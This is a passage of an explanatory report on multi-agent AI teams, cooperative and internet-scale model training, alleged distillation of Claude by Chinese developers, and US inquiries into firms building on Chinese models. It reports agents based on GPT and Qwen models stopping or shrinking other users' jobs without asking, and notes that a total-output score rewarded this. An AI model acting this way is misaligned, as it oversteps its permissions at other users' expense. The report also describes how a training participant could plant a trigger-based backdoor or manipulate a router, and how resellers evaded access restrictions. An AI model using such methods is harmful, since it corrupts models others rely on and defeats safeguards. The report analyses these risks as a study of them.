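In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as one from a user who had to eat early because of medication, and the teams did worse on those too.

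The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would reward behaviour that the other users would presumably resent.

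In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in many runs it ordered before the message arrived. Some technical changes helped. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% met the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised the team's score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of sixteen did not.

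Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse. But each remedy worked in a particular setting, and someone with authority over the whole system had to install it. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may have that authority in systems that arise on their own.

### How closely the laboratory resembles the outside world

When agents from different companies interact, they may run on different models, follow private instructions and keep their own records. The networks in these experiments were much more uniform. Vaid's agents had the same instructions and shared a record. The agents in *Worse Together* served users with different goals, which is closer to the case of separate organisations, but each team used a single model and the researchers controlled the platform.

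Using identical agents can cause failures. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine identical agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups based on one GPT model completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent was given a different number in its instructions, but fell to 5.1 when all nine were given the same number. Groups based on a Gemini model also did best with different numbers, but those based on a Claude Haiku model did not benefit from them. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice and collide, so agents from different companies might avoid some of the failures seen in the laboratory.

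Agents from different companies could also fail in ways that these experiments don't cover. A company may have reasons to hide information from a competitor's agent or to ignore that agent's warnings. The coordinator did well partly because it could see every user's request, and rival companies might not agree to give any one agent that much information. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This is simple inside one company, but companies that share a code repository would first have to agree on who runs the tests.

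The experiments are good evidence that a model can behave differently in a group than alone, because the researchers changed the group and kept the model the same. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens between organisations. A better test would mix models from several developers, give their agents separate owners and private instructions, and let the first mistake occur on its own instead of planting one.

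## Trials of training one model across several organisations

Organisations can also train one model together, usually because none of them has enough data or computing power alone. Unlike someone who merges finished models, they can decide in advance who checks each contribution and who may stop the work.

### Federated learning

Suppose the hospital in Tallinn wants to train Heron-Med together with a hospital in Riga, and neither may share its patients' notes. In federated learning, the usual form of joint training, they share only changes to the weights. In each round, the coordinator sends out the current weights, w, and hospital i sends back its changes to them (its update, Δᵢ) and the number of notes it trained on, nᵢ. The coordinator counts each update in proportion to those notes. With n notes in total, the new weights are

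w′ = w + Σ (nᵢ / n) Δᵢ.

Suppose one weight starts at 10. Training on Tallinn's 3,000 notes raises it by 2, and training on Riga's 1,000 notes lowers it by 4. Each change is weighted by that city's share of the notes, so the new value is 10 + 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 10.5.

The notes never leave the hospitals, but the updates depend on them and can reveal something about them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) mentions this weakness and adds that developers have seldom used federated learning for language models, because keeping all the participants in step takes a lot of resources and the resulting models are worse. To protect the notes, the participants can add noise that hides the effect of any single record, or the coordinator can use a form of encryption that lets it add up updates without reading them. However, this encryption makes training less safe in another way, because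 it prevents the coordinator from checking each update for sabotage.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) describes two proofs of concept that coordinated training across four sites. In one, India's government-backed BharatGen project and Monash University in Australia jointly trained a model while each kept its data in its own country. The consortium calls this an initial demonstration, so it is not yet evidence that such models match those trained on pooled data.

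### Joining separately trained parts

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids the constant exchange of updates. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of model whose layers each contain several alternative blocks (the experts) and a router that picks some of them for each fragment of text. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. Shi and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

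1. One organisation trains an ordinary model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates certain blocks of that model and trains only the duplicates on its own data, next to the frozen originals. It also trains a short list of numbers, r, that describes the kind of text its expert suits.
3. The owners hand over their experts and lists, but not their data.
4. Somebody puts the experts side by side and stacks the lists to form the router. If x is the model's internal representation of a fragment, the router scores each expert by r · x and uses the highest scorers.

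Each owner trains its expert to work with the same frozen originals, so the experts are compatible even though the owners never train together. In a version with four experts, leaving out this step cut the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8, only slightly above the public model's 36.9.

The full version has eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which it uses 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best older way of combining separately trained models. (That is a gain of 24% over the public model. The paper's headline figure is 41%, and it isn't clear how the two fit together.)

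Shi and colleagues also compared the four-expert version of FlexOlmo with a model trained on all the data at once. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. The centrally trained model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with the same amount of data, which took about twice as much computing. Keeping the data apart therefore lowers quality somewhat when computing power is not the limit.

The research team acted as all the data owners, with no outside organisation taking part, and used collections of news, code, Reddit posts and similar text in place of private data. The results show that the method works technically, but not how companies with real private data would behave.

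The team also checked whether the experts leak their data. It gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many they could complete almost word for word in ten attempts. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on those documents, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the maths expert and 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. A news publisher might accept FlexOlmo's rate, but a hospital probably shouldn't. Shi and colleagues recommend training with added noise where the data are sensitive.

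### Training over the internet

Other projects pool machines rather than data to train a model that no participant could afford alone. The training text is usually public, so these projects do little for privacy.

The main obstacle is slow connections between participants. Inside a data centre, machines exchange updates after every training step. At a typical home upload speed, training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In most projects, each participant therefore trains alone for many steps, then compresses its update before sending it.

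*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. It sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 64 × 14 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight instead of the usual 32, so the update shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each participant kept a record of what it left out and added most of this to later updates.

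The table compares this run with two earlier ones and with two models trained in data centres. The score is each model's average across the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran on all five.

| Model | Weights | Text fragments | Participants | Exchange of updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved in advance, up to 14 machines at a time | About every 38 minutes | 57.7 |
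| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved in advance | Every step, compressed | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI's Templar project) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone, at least 70 in total and about 17 per round | Every 20 minutes | 69.6 |
| K2 (LLM360) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | – | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | – | 71.3 |

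Covenant-72B did about as well as centrally trained models of its size, although the models also differed in training data and methods. But one of those models, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned now. Consilience was the largest distributed run up to that time, according to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, but it scored 24% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

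A participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 processors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) found a way to use gaming graphics cards instead. They split the layers of a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, so each contributor's machine held only one stage. Small coordinating programs passed each piece of text through one machine per stage, then sent the corrections back. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their weights together every 20 steps, covering every weight once in 400 steps.

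The run lasted 40 days, with 330 contributed machines joining and leaving. It did 63% as much training as a data centre would have with the same computing power. Avraham and colleagues compared it with a central run of the same model, which is a fairer test than comparing different companies' models. The distributed run's result was only slightly worse.

Templar's successor dropped the shared updates. In Teutonic, a competition that ran from June to August 2026, anyone could download the current best model, train it in any way and submit the result. The submission became the new best model if it predicted text better by a set margin at a strict level of statistical confidence. Of 2,163 submissions, 203 succeeded. The resulting model has 8.6 billion weights, although its developer had promised a trillion at the launch, as TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reported. Its model card, dendriteholdings'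 *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives it an average of 62.3 on eleven tests, against 57.6 for the much larger Covenant-72B. Nobody has reproduced these scores, and the card doesn't establish whether the test questions were in the training data.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per text fragment. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier training runs over the internet used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, and that frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much. Covenant-72B falls within the range of those earlier runs, so it did little to narrow the gap with frontier models.

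0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying that it and China Mobile trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. A larger model does not necessarily mean a larger run, because the computation also depends on how much text the model trained on. 0G Labs has started to retrain the model in public and promises to release the new weights.

The amount of computation used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that the networks can attract enough machines this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

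The size of the gap in 2026 is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, but a developer does not have to use all of it for one training run. Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Whether one participant can spoil the model

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a primer on another training network, lists malicious participants among the main obstacles to training outside data centres. If updates are simply averaged, one malicious participant can outweigh all the others by sending a very large update. For example, if nineteen participants send updates of size 1 and the twentieth sends one of size 100, the twentieth contributes 5 to the average, while the other nineteen together contribute at most 0.95.

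Lidin and colleagues therefore rescaled updates relative to the median size, which in this example would cut the bad update's contribution to 0.05. A validator, a program that scores participants, also applied a sample of the updates to the model one at a time and measured whether each made predictions on a small batch of text better or worse. The validator gave each participant its own share of the training text. A participant got a negative score if its update helped more on other text than on its own share, because it had probably copied someone else's work.

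On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. The run accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept some participants in reserve, so an unused update was not necessarily malicious. Nobody planted attackers to test how many the validator would catch, so the good final scores show only that no one ruined the model's general abilities.

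The validator's checks and the rescaling of updates don't rule out subtler damage. An update could improve predictions on ordinary text and also teach the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, which the validator's small batches would almost never contain. An attacker with several accounts could also send several modest updates that push in the same direction, and rescaling would not remove them.

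Teutonic has the same weakness to a greater degree because each winner replaces the whole model. The best version was the 191st winner, and a fault somebody hid in an early winner could have survived in all the later ones. The model card doesn't name any of the 12 datasets used or document any safety training.

Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, relied more on controlling who could join. Its admission service can check a machine's speed, its owner's identity and whether its software is unmodified. Only the company's own machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues tested this setup by disconnecting up to five simulated contributors at a time during an exchange, and over 90% of the data still got through. In smaller trial runs, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the failing machines were removed. These tests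 covered breakdowns, but not a contributor who passed the admission checks and then sent plausible but harmful weights.

FlexOlmo keeps each owner's contribution separate, so a team that suspects an expert can test the model with and without it. But each owner also trains the numbers that help determine when the router uses that owner's expert. An owner could perhaps inflate these numbers so that the expert handles text outside its field. Shi and colleagues tested the model's abilities and data leakage, but did not test whether an owner could manipulate the router in this way.

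### Withdrawing, releasing and stopping

A participant in federated learning or Covenant-72B can leave at any time, but its past updates remain mixed into the weights. The surest way to remove them is to return to a version from before the participant joined and repeat the training without its updates. In FlexOlmo, whoever runs the model can delete one expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. However, an owner that withdraws its expert cannot make people delete it from copies they have already downloaded.

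Every participant in training Covenant-72B had a complete copy of the model, so any of them could have published it at any point, with or without safety training. Covenant AI published the weights and a chat version. It reported results from thirteen tests of the chat version's abilities, but none from tests of whether it refuses harmful requests.

Agora is designed to prevent this, and no outside contributor held the full weights. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds them, but Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and its machines saved copies of the other stages, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole model.

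Pluralis could also have stopped the run by switching off its own machines. It could remove an individual contributor by not renewing the digital pass that other machines checked before connecting. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised in this respect and say they want later versions to work without a central organiser.

Control over Covenant-72B was less clear. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Templar's *Checkpoint One* explains that validators assign the rewards, and that the validator with the largest deposit also stores the saved versions of the model from which latecomers start. If that validator had stopped, most participants would probably have left for lack of pay, but any group of them could have continued training from the copies they held.

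A month after the model's release, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of "decentralization theatre", as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to the company's projects and put pressure on it by selling tokens. Steeves replied that he could not suspend payments and had only sold tokens like any other holder, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He did not answer the charge that he effectively controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network. The dispute leaves it unclear who could have halted the training, and an outside authority would also have struggled to find out. Steeves is the first author of the technical report on Teutonic, which replaced Templar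 on the network.

Supporters of pooled training argue that it spreads power over AI beyond a few rich companies and lets organisations use data they could never share. So far, different projects have achieved different parts of this. Agora let owners of gaming computers contribute, but Pluralis stayed in charge. Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could afford the hardware, which in practice meant about 17 participants at a time. Federated learning and FlexOlmo offer imperfect protection for data, while the training runs conducted over the internet used public text.

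The opposing worry is that a government may have nobody to regulate. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for overseeing AI assume that powerful models come from a few large data centres, which are easy to find. If training over the internet became competitive, it would limit the size of model that such rules could control. None of the runs so far is large enough to test this, and most had an organiser whom a regulator could have approached. An order to Pluralis would probably have stopped its 2026 run. If the company succeeds in removing itself from the design, a regulator would have to reach hundreds of contributors, possibly in dozens of countries, while the training continued.

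## Government and company reports of large-scale copying

A company that distils a competitor's hosted model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use and has good reason to keep quiet. The competitor can see the requests sent to its model but not the training that uses the responses. Most public evidence therefore comes from American AI companies and the US government, which have commercial and political reasons to want the copying stopped.

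### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers went through resellers, who run many accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes.

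| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data led to particular researchers; accounts shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
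| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%.

A single request for training data can look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers also switch quickly to new models, so the switch supports the accusation only in combination with the other evidence.

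Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions and that other companies had sometimes seen the same actors. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts to copy their own models, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. But Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. The count for each developer is also less certain because it depends on how well Anthropic separated distillation from resellers' other traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

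### Larger numbers and diverted customers

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported far more copying. The company attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The combined total is about eleven times the February total, though better detection may explain some of the increase. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one exchange per account every 100 seconds.

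These totals don't measure how much text went into training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same to some customers who used its models through outside coding tools.

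This diversion is a safety problem even if nobody trains on the answers. A company that tested Kimi through Moonshot's API may have tested Claude instead, in which case its results would be weak evidence of how Kimi's published weights behave. Customers also sent confidential material to a company they had not chosen. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed working passwords from several major firms this way, and Anthropic could read them.

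### The US advisory of September 2026

Two days before Anthropic's second report, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) jointly published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of text fragments from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

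The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. The developers also spread their requests over several cloud providers and share premium subscriptions within teams. The agencies recommend that US companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share what they find with each other.

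They also conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than just a supplement. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large number of requests doesn't show how much of a finished model's ability came from those requests.

### Errors in the advisory

The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The release dates of several of the twelve are inconsistent with that timeline.

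| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 unless it had access to them before their release. None of the American models in the table was available in time for the original V3 or R1.

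DeepSeek kept updating both models, releasing a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 that December. All the listed models came out early enough to contribute to V3.2, so the agencies may have the right company and models but the wrong dates. They may also have listed every American model that DeepSeek used at any time under its two most famous products.

In the advisory, the agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek trained before most of the models on the advisory's list existed. Some hidden cost is still possible because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available, but the list is weak evidence for it.

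Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, and does not forbid training other models on its output. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account or a reseller. The list therefore mixes permitted use with the unauthorised access the agencies complain about. It also counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana.

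The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, when it was still new, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so the company had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. Anthropic reports one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models, but its account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus, an older line of models.

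The copying may still have happened. Anthropic's reports are better evidence that it did, because the company could observe the requests. But the advisory does not reliably show which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from its own technological strength. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026), the ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies, and the companies had issued no publicly known rebuttal. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, did not respond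 to a request for comment, but it was sent outside business hours, so little can be concluded from their silence.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reported that the ministry also accused some American companies of abusing their market position by imposing overly broad geographic restrictions.

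The ministry's charge of double standards rests largely on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. This is a weak comparison, since a company that downloads a published model and follows its licence has the developer's permission. The American company xAI is a better example. Elon Musk admitted in court that it had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The advisory mentions xAI's Grok only as a target of copying.

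### How much copying explains

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated the effect of the February campaigns. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 text fragments per exchange, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion fragments. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had about 20 billion, so the collected text was enough to improve a model noticeably, but he did not think it was crucial to the Chinese models' abilities.

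The September figures weaken part of this estimate. DeepSeek's exchanges in two weeks of July numbered about 80 times its February total. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion fragments. But more data doesn't bring a proportional gain. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert put typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. Unless Alibaba's training was very unusual, it must have discarded most of its exchanges or used them for something else.

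Lambert mainly argues that copied answers can give a model a start in an unfamiliar subject, such as advanced physics, but that developers then rely heavily on reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to make its own attempts at problems, so the developer still needs a great deal of computing power and skill. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also attributes the larger gains to reinforcement learning. Lambert and Beren have both worked on models trained partly on other models' output, so they have some interest in seeing the practice as ordinary, but their explanation is technically plausible.

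Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent developers distil because they lack user data, while those inside large technology companies depend on distillation much less. Anthropic later attributed the largest distillation campaign it had identified to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which is some evidence against this theory.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much, which version produced it or how Moonshot obtained it. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Several researchers objected that there was no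 evidence for this, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Lambert thinks, based on the timing, that Fable probably had no effect on K3.

A good measurement of how much copying helped would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do with their own models. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures with that claim. Copying probably saved the accused companies time and money, but the claim that it is the core of their work remains unproven.

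Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting copying. Better detection could slow the development of later models, but a distilled model keeps what it has already learned.

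### Whether copies lack safeguards

Anthropic would lose business to copying even if every copy were harmless. It argues that copying is also a safety risk, because the copies gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards that limit their use. In February Anthropic said distilled models were unlikely to retain those safeguards, and in September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer.

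This is clearly true of filters and account checks, which run on Anthropic's computers, but less clear for trained refusals. In the distillation experiments described earlier, some students kept most of their refusals after training on harmless answers, while others lost many. All of those students had already received safety training. A company that distils Claude can also train its own model to refuse.

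Chinese developers do add restrictions to their models. Moonshot later removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the requests that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek were for inoffensive replies from Claude to questions about dissidents and party leaders. DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its models to avoid those subjects.

The safety of a copy therefore depends heavily on what its developer does after the copying. Testing the finished Chinese models with harmful requests would show how safe they are. To tell whether distillation caused any weakness, researchers would also need to compare them with a similar model that had not learned from Claude.

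### Whether copying defeats restrictions

The resellers got around Anthropic's decision not to serve China, at least for models that it sells to the public elsewhere. Only approved customers can use Claude Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil either, though it could have missed some. This suggests that checking individual customers protects a model better than blocking whole countries, but it also means that far fewer people can use the model.

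Claude Fable 5 is harder to protect because it is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter filters. A filter can stop Fable from answering dangerous questions about hacking or biology, but another model can still learn from its answers about ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in both fields even when the answers it learns from contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with almost any subject.

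If so, filtering out dangerous answers doesn't fully prevent others from copying the ability behind them. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved at hacking despite Moonshot's cuts, which makes this plausible, but Anthropic hasn't said how large the effect of distillation is. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of one model on harmless answers, one on answers from a strong teacher and the other on answers from a weak one, and compare the copies on tests of dangerous abilities.

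Resellers can weaken safeguards even without distillation, because they hide who the user is. Anthropic found one platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer later sent sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

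### What the countermeasures cost honest users

Behaviour that looks like distillation often has an innocent explanation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the agencies' warning signs, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits and groups of accounts that behave alike. A business whose AI agents work overnight could show all of these. A safety researcher may also appear to be distilling a model when sending thousands of nearly identical requests to measure how often it refuses.

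Because copiers are rare, even an accurate detector could mostly flag honest users. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 copiers and 999 honest users, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. The experiments on monitoring across accounts had the same problem.

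The agencies' more troubling recommendation is that companies act in secret. According to Help Net Security, they suggest sending suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them, or varying the reasoning and style of the answers. Once a company has confirmed the copying, it can alter answers without notice. An honest user who is refused openly can complain or go elsewhere, but may not know to do so if the company acts in secret.

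Keeping the change secret has a practical advantage, because copiers who learn that an account has been detected can move to another, as Alibaba did when Anthropic banned one group of its accounts. But a secret change also invalidates an honest customer's tests. If the firm behind the medicines app had built it on a hosted model, it might test the strong model, then unknowingly serve patients with the weaker one and have no reason to test again.

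Researchers could publish false results for the same reason. A study of refusals might measure a response to suspected copying instead of the model's normal behaviour. The agencies want companies that change a model to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. That helps the researchers a company knows about, but many researchers use ordinary accounts, and those who criticise a company may not want to register with it.

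Altered answers can also harm people who never used the original model. If a copier trains a model on these answers and publishes it, other organisations may build on a model with deliberately introduced weaknesses. Changes of style may do little damage, and one of the agencies' suggestions is to give correct information through different reasoning. Wrong answers would be much riskier. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, so a company that supplied insecure code to punish a copier might make the copy more dangerous as well as less useful.

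Other countermeasures place smaller burdens on all users. The agencies suggest adding controlled random noise to a model's output, which makes copying harder but can also make the answers less accurate. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default, and it may ask accounts from restricted countries for proof of identity, according to Inc. Russia. Summaries are less useful to copiers, but they also make it harder for honest users to find out where the model went wrong. Copiers exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups the most, so Anthropic has also tightened checks on these, which burdens students and researchers more than ordinary customers.

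OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on copying attempts in April 2026, according to The Insider. Combining their data can reveal a campaign that looks minor to each company alone. The exchange would probably harm honest users less if it were limited to confirmed cases. If the companies also share suspicions, an honest user could lose access to all three because of one company's false alarm, and a user who has been secretly moved to a weaker model would not know to appeal.

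## Investigations of organisations that build on others' models

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, but many American companies also build products on open-weight models from China. In 2026, two US House committees investigated three companies that do so. The results show in unusual detail how businesses use a model that someone else trained, although the committees' chairmen were arguing for a policy and kept part of their evidence secret.

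### The House investigation

In an April letter to the short-term rental company Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) announced a joint investigation into the national security risks of Chinese models in American products. They also wrote to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July they extended the investigation to the food delivery company DoorDash. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the resulting 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

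All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The House Committee on Homeland Security also lists classified briefings, closed-door meetings with agencies and academics, and consultations with leading AI developers and security executives. Some of those consulted had an interest in the outcome, because a developer that sells access to a closed model competes with the free models under investigation.

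The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Their letter to DoorDash cited a public post in which the company's co-founder described using a Chinese model. The three companies were therefore not a random sample and can't show how common such use is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation that any of the companies had broken the law.

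### What the three companies do

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. Together they might have cost as little as $125,000, so DoorDash tried many models but did not necessarily rely heavily on them. The company estimated that replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

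Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its main coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own brand. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, and Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor may also have a commercial reason, because it has helped to train SpaceX's own Grok models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

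### Why they chose Chinese models

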